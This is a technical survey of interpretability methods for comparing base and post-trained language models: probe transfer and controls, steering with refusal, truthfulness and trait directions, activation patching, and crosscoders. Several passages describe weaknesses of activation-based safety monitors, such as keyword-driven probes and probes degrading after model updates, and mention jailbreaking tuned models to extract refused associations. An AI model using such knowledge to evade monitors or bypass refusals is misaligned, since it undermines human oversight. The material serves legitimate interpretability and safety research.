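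| Random directions | Score the prompts along randomly chosen directions | Almost any direction would work |
| Unrelated directions | Build directions from labels such as prompt length | The rotation is specific to the property |
| Independent test set | Test on prompts from a different source | The probe relies on quirks of one dataset |

Shuffling the labels should bring the probe's score down to chance. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) fitted separate probes to a base model and its RL-trained version, and reported an AUROC of 0.48 with shuffled labels. *Represented but misread* shuffled the labels only among texts derived from the same source, so that the control kept any differences in topic.

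Comparing a probe with random directions can show that a weak result means very little. Heidari and colleagues tested whether their probe's score predicted how strongly a model's output indicated that it was being tested. The strongest correlation in any model or layer was below 0.19, and in four of the six models, random directions gave a higher correlation than the probe's best.

Tsatsos built 38 unrelated directions from labels such as whether a prompt was longer than average or began with "How". Distillation rotated these about as much as the safety direction, and it rotated the prompt-length direction more than the safety direction in every model family. The rotation was therefore a general effect of distillation, not evidence that distillation had targeted the model's representation of harm.

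### When the probe detects keywords

The text-only classifier is the most important control for transfer. Both checkpoints receive the same words, so a probe that detects certain words will probably transfer well even if neither model represents the property of interest. For example, if a model caves mostly on medical questions, a probe for caving might only detect medical vocabulary.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that detected malicious requests with over 98% accuracy on the datasets used for training. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 84% to 100% on the same task. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from another source, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 31%.

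The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. The probes had apparently learned what a typical malicious request looks like, including the phrasing.

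Tsatsos's probes did better on this test, at least on XSTest, where the base probes beat the best text-only classifier's AUROC of 0.728 by 0.15 to 0.20. He then tested the probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. All the classifiers had been trained only on XSTest.

| Base model | Probe on OR-Bench | Margin over text-only classifier | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
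|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text-only classifier overlapped. The probes falsely flagged only 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, so they seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt appears. Transfer still worked on OR-Bench, where moving the base probe to a successor changed its AUROC by −0.015 to +0.053, so a probe can transfer reliably even if it doesn't measure the intended property.

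The OR-Bench results also show why AUROC is not enough if the probe will be used to make decisions. The base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though that can push more prompts above a fixed threshold.

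### When transfer fails

A probe can fail to transfer even when the second checkpoint still contains the information, because the activations may have shifted, changed scale or rotated. A uniform shift or overall change of scale affects decisions at a fixed threshold but leaves AUROC unchanged. Rotation, or rescaling some coordinates more than others, can also reduce AUROC.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often a probe performs worse after the model it was trained on is updated. The study took two instruction-tuned models and fine-tuned them further with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The old probe lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 43% of these tests. Across all the updates in the study, including ones that only compressed the model, losses this large occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information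 and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

In 42 cases that Duan checked, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the activations. He also repaired old probes without new labels by running both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard that a probe recover half the lost AUROC or exceed 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse.

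*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map plus an offset restored their performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the activations had also changed in other ways. But in another of the paper's experiments, newly trained probes also lost accuracy, which indicates that the information itself was gone.

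If a probe retrained on the other checkpoint succeeds, the information is present there, but it may lie along a different direction. Successful realignment shows that one model's activations can predict the relevant part of the other's. Neither result would support the claim that both models use exactly the same direction.

Transfer can also fail at one token position and succeed at another. *Represented but misread* trained probes to tell whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and compared six base models with their final tuned versions. At the tokens of the text itself, transferring the probe lowered d′ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average drop reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

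The result for the text tokens is only limited evidence, because many of those probes scored so high that a small loss would not show. The short chat messages left more room for a loss, and the largest loss on them was 0.16. In four of the six families, probes trained directly on the tuned model also did worse at the last token than those trained on the base model, for at least one set of texts. Post-training seems to have reorganised and weakened the information at that position.

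This may partly explain why Duan found more failures than Tsatsos. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged over the final tokens of plain text. The studies also used different models and fine-tuning methods, so this explanation is a guess. For a bias such as caving to a user's suggestion, researchers should test both the tokens of the suggestion and the position just before the answer, because tuning may change how the model responds to the suggestion without changing how it represents it.

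### When successful transfer tells little

A probe is almost certain to transfer if training barely changed the activations. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos compared base models with checkpoints trained from them by RL alone. Activations for the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and the probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. He left these checkpoints out of the main study because he could not use them to test whether a probe still works after the activations change substantially.

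*RL's Razor* (2025) measured how much training changed models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, RL-trained models scored 0.94 and SFT-trained models 0.56. RL can have a larger effect, however. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used a probe to predict which task the prompt had assigned to a name. As RL on coding tasks continued, the accuracy of the base model's probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of retrained probes fell less, to 0.792. Measuring how far the activations have moved is therefore better than assuming it from the training method.

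Even when training has changed the activations substantially, successful transfer doesn't show that the model uses the information. In an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, a model's internal state contains a value z that is either 0 or 1. The model scores its first answer 0 and its second answer z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always chooses the first answer, even though a probe can recover z perfectly.

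*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model uses such information. It studied associations that tuned models usually refuse to state, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the percentage who are women. Questions about these associations often have no reliable answer, but the researchers were interested in the answers the models would give.

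They first asked the base versions of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Yi-6B for a number about an occupation, country or person. They trained a probe to predict that number from the base model's activations on a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name. They then applied the probe to the tuned model's activations and compared its predictions with the tuned model's answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass refusals.

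For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base probe predicted these answers about as well as a probe trained on the tuned model. It often failed for political figures and invented names, but the tuned model's probe also did poorly in many of those cases, so there may have been little stable information to transfer. Both kinds of probe may look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers reported results from the layer with the highest correlation on the evaluation data.

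Finally, they jailbroke the tuned models into comparing pairs of entities, for example by saying which of two occupations had the higher average IQ. They turned the choices into a ranking and compared it with the predictions of probes trained on the tuned models. For Gemma-2 9B, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for both the average IQ and the percentage of women in an occupation. This makes it more plausible that the same associations influence the model's judgements, but the choices could instead depend on other information that correlates with the probe's predictions. Testing whether the associations influence the choices requires changing the activations, as researchers have done with directions for truthfulness and refusal.

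## Testing whether the base model's direction causes the behaviour

Steering can test whether a model's answers depend on the information a probe detects. Researchers take a direction from the base model, add it to the tuned model's activations and check whether the tuned model's behaviour changes. If it does, the tuned model's later layers respond to a direction that existed before post-training.

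This alone doesn't show that the direction explains the bias. To a first approximation, a cue's effect on the answer through a direction d is a product of two factors:

effect of the cue through d = (shift along d that the cue causes) × (change in the answer per unit of shift)

Steering measures only the second factor, because the researchers supply the shift themselves. Suppose each unit of shift along d raises the log-odds of caving by 0.5. Steering by 10 units raises them by 5, which is enough to change most answers. But if a user's hint in ordinary use shifts the activation by only 0.2 units along d, that shift raises the log-odds by 0.1.

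### The procedure

1. Extract a direction from each checkpoint. Use the same prompts, format, layer and token position for both.
2. Match the strength. Scale both directions to the same length before adding them.
3. Steer the tuned model with the base model's direction, on prompts that played no part in extracting it. Try several strengths and layers.
4. Repeat with the tuned model's own direction, with random directions of the same length, and with a direction computed from shuffled labels.
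5. Remove the base model's direction from the tuned model on prompts that normally trigger the bias, and check whether the bias weakens.
6. Repeat the test in reverse, steering the base model with the tuned model's direction.

The second step matters because the typical length of an activation changes during training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore set the strength relative to the model they were steering:

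h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the extracted direction before scaling, and μ is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

### Truthfulness directions transfer

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) steered tuned models with the base model's directions for truthfulness and refusal, and got very different results from the two directions. They mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version of it, and the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3.

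The truthfulness experiments used short true and false statements from six datasets, such as statements about which country a city is in. The direction was the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements from five of the datasets, and it was tested on the sixth. In the steering test, the models answered TRUE or FALSE after four worked examples in the prompt, so the base model didn't need a chat format.

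Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). When steering pushes false statements towards TRUE, the score is:

effect = (D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

A score of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model became certain the false statements were true. For example, if D rises from −0.8 to 0.6, the effect is 1.4 / 1.8 = 0.78. A matching formula covers steering from TRUE to FALSE. The table shows the results for Meta's Instruct model.

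| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own | Probe accuracy, base | Steering effect, own | Steering effect, base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

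The Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint gave similar results. On the city statements, its own direction had an effect of 0.91 and the base model's 0.92. In a second model family, Mistral-7B, the two steering effects never differed by more than 0.02.

The base model's direction did slightly better than the tuned model's own in 11 of the 12 Llama comparisons. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so the base vectors could have done better only because they were longer. The overall result is still good evidence that both models can use the same direction when they judge simple facts. It is weaker evidence about biases, since pretraining teaches most of these facts directly.

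### Refusal directions mostly do not

To find a refusal direction, Du and colleagues took the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They tried every layer and several token positions and kept the most effective direction. They then added it to the model's activations while it answered harmless requests, and counted answers that began with phrases such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

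| Model steered | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base model's direction made Meta's Instruct model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse all of them. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction. However, the base direction caused more refusals in the Tülu 3 checkpoint than in the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model easier to push into refusing, and that the DPO used for the Instruct model may have reduced this tendency. This comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO, because Meta did not train its Instruct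 model from the Tülu 3 checkpoint.

The test setup may also explain some of the failure to transfer. The tuned models used their official chat formats, while the Llama base model used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. The Llama base direction came from the fourth-last token of the prompt, and the Instruct direction came from the last. Du and colleagues also added the refusal vectors at their original lengths, so a short base vector would have had less effect. These choices did not prevent transfer to the Tülu 3 checkpoint, but they make the 8% figure weaker evidence that the base model lacks a usable refusal direction.

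Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests even without steering, compared with 90% for chat models. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs from the table, a direction taken from the chat model could both cause and prevent refusal in the base model. So the base models' later layers respond to the chat models' direction, even though the base models' own direction has little effect in the chat models.

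One possible explanation is that the labels record whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model refused it. A chat model refuses most harmful requests, so the difference between its two averages reflects refusal as well as harmful content. A base model refuses only about half of them, so its direction may mostly reflect harmful content. Comparing harmful requests that the base model refused with those it answered would test this.

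Some of these base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data. LLaMA 1 7B can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts, because its data predate ChatGPT, and Kissane and colleagues found that it did not fit the pattern in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. But models don't seem to need chatbot transcripts to learn to refuse. A follow-up test in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too* used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older text collection called the Pile. The model refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain format, and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant.

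### Trait directions form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions that make a model's text evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a trait, so they gave the models a description of a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite. The models then continued openings such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept those that were coherent and showed the intended trait or its opposite. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations on the continuations that showed the trait and those that showed its opposite.

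In OLMo-3 7B, the first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Traits developed at different rates, and steering barely affected humour even at the end. In Apertus 8B, directions already existed at the first public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The directions could have formed earlier in both models, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text.

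Directions from the base checkpoints also steered the released models, and those from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects. The earliest OLMo-3 directions worked even though their cosine similarity with the final pretraining directions was only about 0.3. But post-training changed how strongly the models responded. In OLMo-3, steering towards the evil and sycophantic traits became less effective after DPO, and RL made little further difference. In the released Apertus model, evil directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect.

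To check that the directions were specific to each trait, the researchers steered OLMo-3 base checkpoints with random directions and with directions built from shuffled labels. The real directions changed the trait scores 3 to 10 times as much. This control does not cover the released models. The researchers also chose new steering strengths for those models, such as raising c for the impolite trait in Apertus from 0.15 to 0.7, so the size of the effect in a base model can't be compared directly with the size in its released version.

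Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these trait directions from pretraining. The evidence supports this in a limited sense, since steering a released model with a direction from early pretraining can make it write sycophantic text. It doesn't show that the direction causes the released model's ordinary sycophancy, because the test prompts were neutral and the steering introduced the trait. A stronger test would be to remove the direction while the model answers prompts that normally make it sycophantic.

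### When steering gives the wrong answer

Steering can work along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil directions from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, yet each raised the evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. If several different directions can produce a trait, successful steering doesn't show which one the model normally uses. The added vectors were also half as long as a typical activation, which may push the model into states that no real prompt produces. Average coherence scores for the steered text ranged from 56 to 72 out of 100.

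Steering can also fail because the strength, layer or token position was wrong. *Represented but misread* therefore included a positive control in each of its steering tests within individual checkpoints, most of which concerned whether a text was by a human or an AI. The control steered along the direction in which the model's own answers varied, which should change the answer if the set-up works. It beat random and shuffled directions of equal length in only 21 of 25 tests, and in only 16 when the comparison directions were scaled to the natural spread of the activations. If the positive control fails, a null result for the direction of interest is very weak evidence that the direction has no effect on the behaviour.

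Steering along a direction can have the opposite effect to the one its labels suggest. In 6 of the 17 tests on authorship, steering along the direction from human to AI texts changed the answer more than steering along almost any of the comparison directions. In all six, moving the activation towards "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human". Each of these results was only modestly significant, and none would remain significant after correcting for the 17 tests.

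These tests also changed the activation at the last token, where the model produces its answer. If the model already answers differently for two classes, the difference between their average activations at that position will partly reflect those answers. Adding that difference back then tends to reproduce the original difference in answers. Across the 25 tests, the correlation between the effect predicted from steering and the original difference in answers was 0.91. A more independent test would steer at an earlier layer, or at the tokens of the text or cue.

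### Representation and readout

The readout is the later computation that turns represented information into an answer. Post-training could change the representation, the readout or both.

In the authorship tests of *Represented but misread*, probes separated human and AI texts well, with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text. The models' own answers were often near chance, and some had a negative d′, meaning the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. With identical prompts, post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34, even though the activations still contained the information needed to tell the texts apart.

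Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the table below, 4.54 is the highest d′ the test could measure.

| Model family | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Final model's answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
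| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

All six base models represented whether the statements were true, but four of them answered poorly. The Gemma figures are less reliable because the base models put only 18% to 32% of their probability on the two possible answers. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on statements without negation tended to rank false negated statements above true ones. Those base models seem to have strongly represented whether the city and country belonged together, which may have outweighed the effect of the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

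The study also tested whether training could make a model use a signal it already represented. It fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as human or AI. On separate newspaper texts, the fine-tuned model's answers had a d′ of 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On short chat messages, however, d′ fell to −0.58. The answers on these messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a probe for AI-written news taken from the original base model. This is fairly direct evidence that fine-tuning can make answers depend on an existing signal, even where that signal is misleading.

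### What patching adds

Probes and answers can suggest that the readout changed, but patching shows where two checkpoints differ. *Represented but misread* ran both checkpoints on the same prompt, then replaced one checkpoint's activations at chosen tokens and a single layer with the other's. Researchers don't need to find the right direction or choose a strength for this, because the replacement is a complete activation that the other model produced.

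For authorship judgements on textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT checkpoint had −0.04. The results below are from layer 16 of 32.

| Checkpoint receiving activations | Unchanged | Other checkpoint's activations for the text | Other checkpoint's activations after the text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Replacing the activations for the text had almost no effect. Replacing those for the question and answer prompt after it restored the SFT checkpoint's performance and removed the base model's. By the middle of the network, the difference between the checkpoints was therefore in the activations for the tokens after the text. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at this layer.

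Results at earlier layers showed that the representation had sometimes changed too. In Apertus, the activations for the text carried part of the authorship difference up to layer 12. For negated statements in OLMo 2, inserting the SFT checkpoint's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could use these activations correctly, so a large part of the change was in the representation. The corresponding maximum was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. Probes on the last token could not have revealed this change because their scores were near-perfect both before and after tuning.

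Du and colleagues also patched activations between checkpoints, using pairs of true and false statements. Patching the base model's activations into the tuned model nearly always had the expected effect, but patching in the other direction often failed. They concluded that post-training preserved the old representations of facts and added new ones. For a bias, the same asymmetry would suggest that the tuned model can still use the base model's signal but may also rely on one added in post-training.

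Patching also has weaknesses. A patch at layer 16 includes all the information those tokens gathered in earlier layers, so it can't show which computation created the difference. The patched model can also behave unlike either original, as when the patched Apertus base model scored −0.42, well below both checkpoints. Because a patch replaces the whole activation, it doesn't show which concept mattered. Gupta and colleagues narrowed the search by patching individual attention heads.

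Researchers can also combine patching with steering by replacing only the part of an activation that lies along the direction of interest:

h ← h + [(h′ · d) − (h · d)] d

Here h comes from the prompt without the cue, h′ from the same model's run with the cue, and d is the base model's direction. The cue now determines the size of the shift, so the test measures both factors in the product at the start of this section. The test still needs random directions for comparison because, as *Represented but misread* notes, changing activations along a chosen direction can affect the answer through an unintended pathway.

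## Finding shared and chat-specific features with a crosscoder

Probes and steering can miss a change that nobody thought to test for. To find such changes, researchers can train a crosscoder on the base and chat models together and look for latents that contribute to only one of them.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024). They used it to follow features from layer to layer within a model and to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Of the 1 million latents in their middle-layer crosscoder, 4,000 to 5,000 seemed specific to each model, although most of these had no obvious meaning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma-2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (October 2024). Of their 16,384 latents,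 about 225 seemed specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model.

### One code and two sets of directions

Researchers run the same text through both models and save each model's activation at the same layer and token. Call the base model's activation x and the chat model's y. The crosscoder's encoder reads both and computes a single strength for each latent j:

fⱼ = max(0, uⱼ · x + vⱼ · y + cⱼ)

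Training sets the vectors uⱼ and vⱼ and the offset cⱼ. Most strengths are zero for any given token. The decoder then rebuilds both activations from the same strengths, using a base direction pⱼ and a chat direction qⱼ for each latent:

x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ pⱼ + constant  and  ŷ = Σⱼ fⱼ qⱼ + constant

Unlike the directions in earlier sections, pⱼ and qⱼ can have any length. Suppose a latent for "the user has stated an opinion" has a chat direction of length 1.0 and a base direction of length 0.05. On a token where its strength is 4, it adds a vector of length 4 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 0.2 to the base reconstruction.

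The original crosscoder minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖)

The first two terms measure the crosscoder's error in reconstructing each activation. The third, an L1 penalty, raises the loss when latents are active, so the crosscoder learns to represent each token with only a few. The coefficient λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

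### The norm difference

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖qⱼ‖ − ‖pⱼ‖) / max(‖qⱼ‖, ‖pⱼ‖)]

For the latent in the example, Δ = ½ [1 + (1.0 − 0.05) / 1.0] = 0.975. Minder and colleagues use these cut-offs:

| Label | Δ | Meaning in terms of length |
|---|---|---|
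| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | The chat direction is at most a fifth as long as the base direction |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | The shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the other |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1.0 | The base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction |

The example latent is chat-only. Latents that fall between the ranges get no label. The cut-offs are conventions, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits new ones for each crosscoder it trains.

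Δ compares only lengths, so a latent can count as shared even if its directions in the two models differ. In Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had directions with a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The problem is worse for models with less in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small models with different architectures, each trained from scratch. In its first crosscoder, many latents counted as shared although their two directions were almost at right angles.

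A difference in overall scale can also distort Δ. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations were generally longer, which raised the scores of shared latents. If every chat activation were 1.25 times as long as its base-model counterpart, a latent otherwise identical in the two models would score 0.6, at the edge of the shared range. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this by dividing each model's activations by a single number that sets their total variance to 1.

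### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which makes model-specific latents possible. Each unit of length removed lowers the penalty by the same amount, so weak directions shrink all the way to zero. If the penalty instead used the length of the combined vector, √(‖pⱼ‖² + ‖qⱼ‖²), shortening a base direction that was already close to zero would barely lower it. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that a combined length does not produce model-specific latents.

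The same property produces false ones. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this happens, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Complete shrinkage follows from the loss for a single latent. Suppose the latent has a strength of 1 whenever it fires, and the concept adds a vector of length a to the base activation. A base direction of length p leaves a squared error of (a − p)² and costs λp. The total,

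(a − p)² + λp,

is smallest at p = a − λ/2, or at p = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, the penalty takes 0.5 off every direction. A concept that adds 1.0 to the chat activation and 0.5 to the base activation ends up with directions of length 0.5 and 0. The latent then has Δ = 1, although the concept is half as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The missing part of the base activation stays in the reconstruction error.

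Latent decoupling occurs because the crosscoder can split one shared latent into two at no extra cost. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength and length 1. The concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on a further 20. Two sets of latents rebuild these activations perfectly:

| Latents | L1 penalty, divided by λ | Active latents, summed over tokens |
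|---|---:|---:|
| One shared (100 tokens), one chat-only (20), one base-only (20) | 200 + 20 + 20 = 240 | 140 |
| One chat-only (120 tokens), one base-only (120) | 120 + 120 = 240 | 240 |

Both solutions have the same penalty, and the second uses fewer latents. But its chat-only latent represents a concept that the base model also represents on 100 of the 120 tokens. The base-only latent reconstructs the concept on those 100 tokens, so the information is in the base reconstruction rather than the error.

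The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and the rest overlapped more in when they fired.

### Checking the label with latent scaling

Latent scaling tests a chat-only latent against the base model's actual activations. It keeps the latent's strengths and chat direction fixed and finds the multiplier β that best fits the activations over many tokens i:

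β(base) = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ q − xᵢ‖² = Σᵢ fᵢ (q · xᵢ) / (‖q‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

Replacing xᵢ with yᵢ gives β(chat). The ratio of the two shows how specific the latent is:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the base activations contain almost nothing along the chat direction when the latent fires, while a ratio near 1 means they contain about as much as the chat activations do.

Suppose the latent with Δ = 0.975 has β(chat) = 1.0 and β(base) = 0.6, so ν = 0.6. On the tokens where the latent fires, the base activations then contain 60% as much of the concept as the chat activations, so "chat-only" is the wrong label. Estimating the concept's relative strength in the base model from the length of the latent's base direction gave only 5%.

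This ratio is an average. In a simplified case that Minder and colleagues work through, β equals the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.6 could therefore mean that the concept is always present in the base model at 60% strength, or present at full strength 60% of the time.

Researchers repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations to find out which kind of error occurred. The reconstruction ratio uses x̂ and ŷ. A high value suggests latent decoupling, because other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. The error ratio uses what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents, and a high value suggests complete shrinkage. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. These thresholds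 are above zero because even a new direction can overlap slightly with unrelated features. If the 0.6 in the example is the reconstruction ratio, the latent fails the test because of decoupling.

### What changed with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B. Both used layer 13 of 26 and had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active on a typical token. The first used the L1 penalty, and the second used BatchTopK, which instead limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values of fⱼ (‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖) and sets the other strengths to zero.

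This removes the direct cause of complete shrinkage, since shortening a weak base direction no longer reduces the loss. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared latent leaves fewer active latents for everything else. In the example above, the solution with a shared latent uses 140 active latents and the split solution uses 240.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. The table includes four other comparisons, and a chat-only latent counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6. In the last two rows, both models had already been post-trained, so "chat-only" means specific to the later model.

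| Models compared | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma-2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
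| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Without latent scaling, the L1 results are almost no evidence that post-training created a feature, because at least half of the candidates were false in every comparison. The BatchTopK labels are much more reliable, but the zeros in the last two rows do not rule out changes from post-training. A feature can become stronger, rotate or fire in new places while its base direction remains more than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

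BatchTopK also favours shared latents. In an example from the paper, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0. When Minder and colleagues selected latents for each model independently, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and ended up with no more chat-specific latents. A small change that affects only the chat model may therefore have no latent of its own, so the absence of a "bias latent" is weak evidence that post-training didn't create a bias.

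### Whether the latents affect behaviour

Latent scaling measures whether a latent describes the activations, but not whether it affects what the model writes. To test this effect, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of selected latents, each multiplied by its strength, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the hybrid's next-token probabilities with the chat model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

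The researchers ran the test on 512 conversations, leaving out the first token of each response. Without any added latents, the divergence was more than three times as large over the next nine tokens as over the whole response, so the base and chat activations differ most in their effect on how an answer begins. Replacing the crosscoder's full base reconstruction with its chat reconstruction removed 59% of the divergence over the whole response and 78% over those nine tokens.

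They ranked latents by Δ and took the top 3,176 from each crosscoder. With BatchTopK, adding the upper half of this list removed 50% of the early divergence, while the lower half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than lower-scoring ones, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead gave results almost as good as BatchTopK's. This is the best evidence that the ratios identify something real, because the hybrid test doesn't depend on them.

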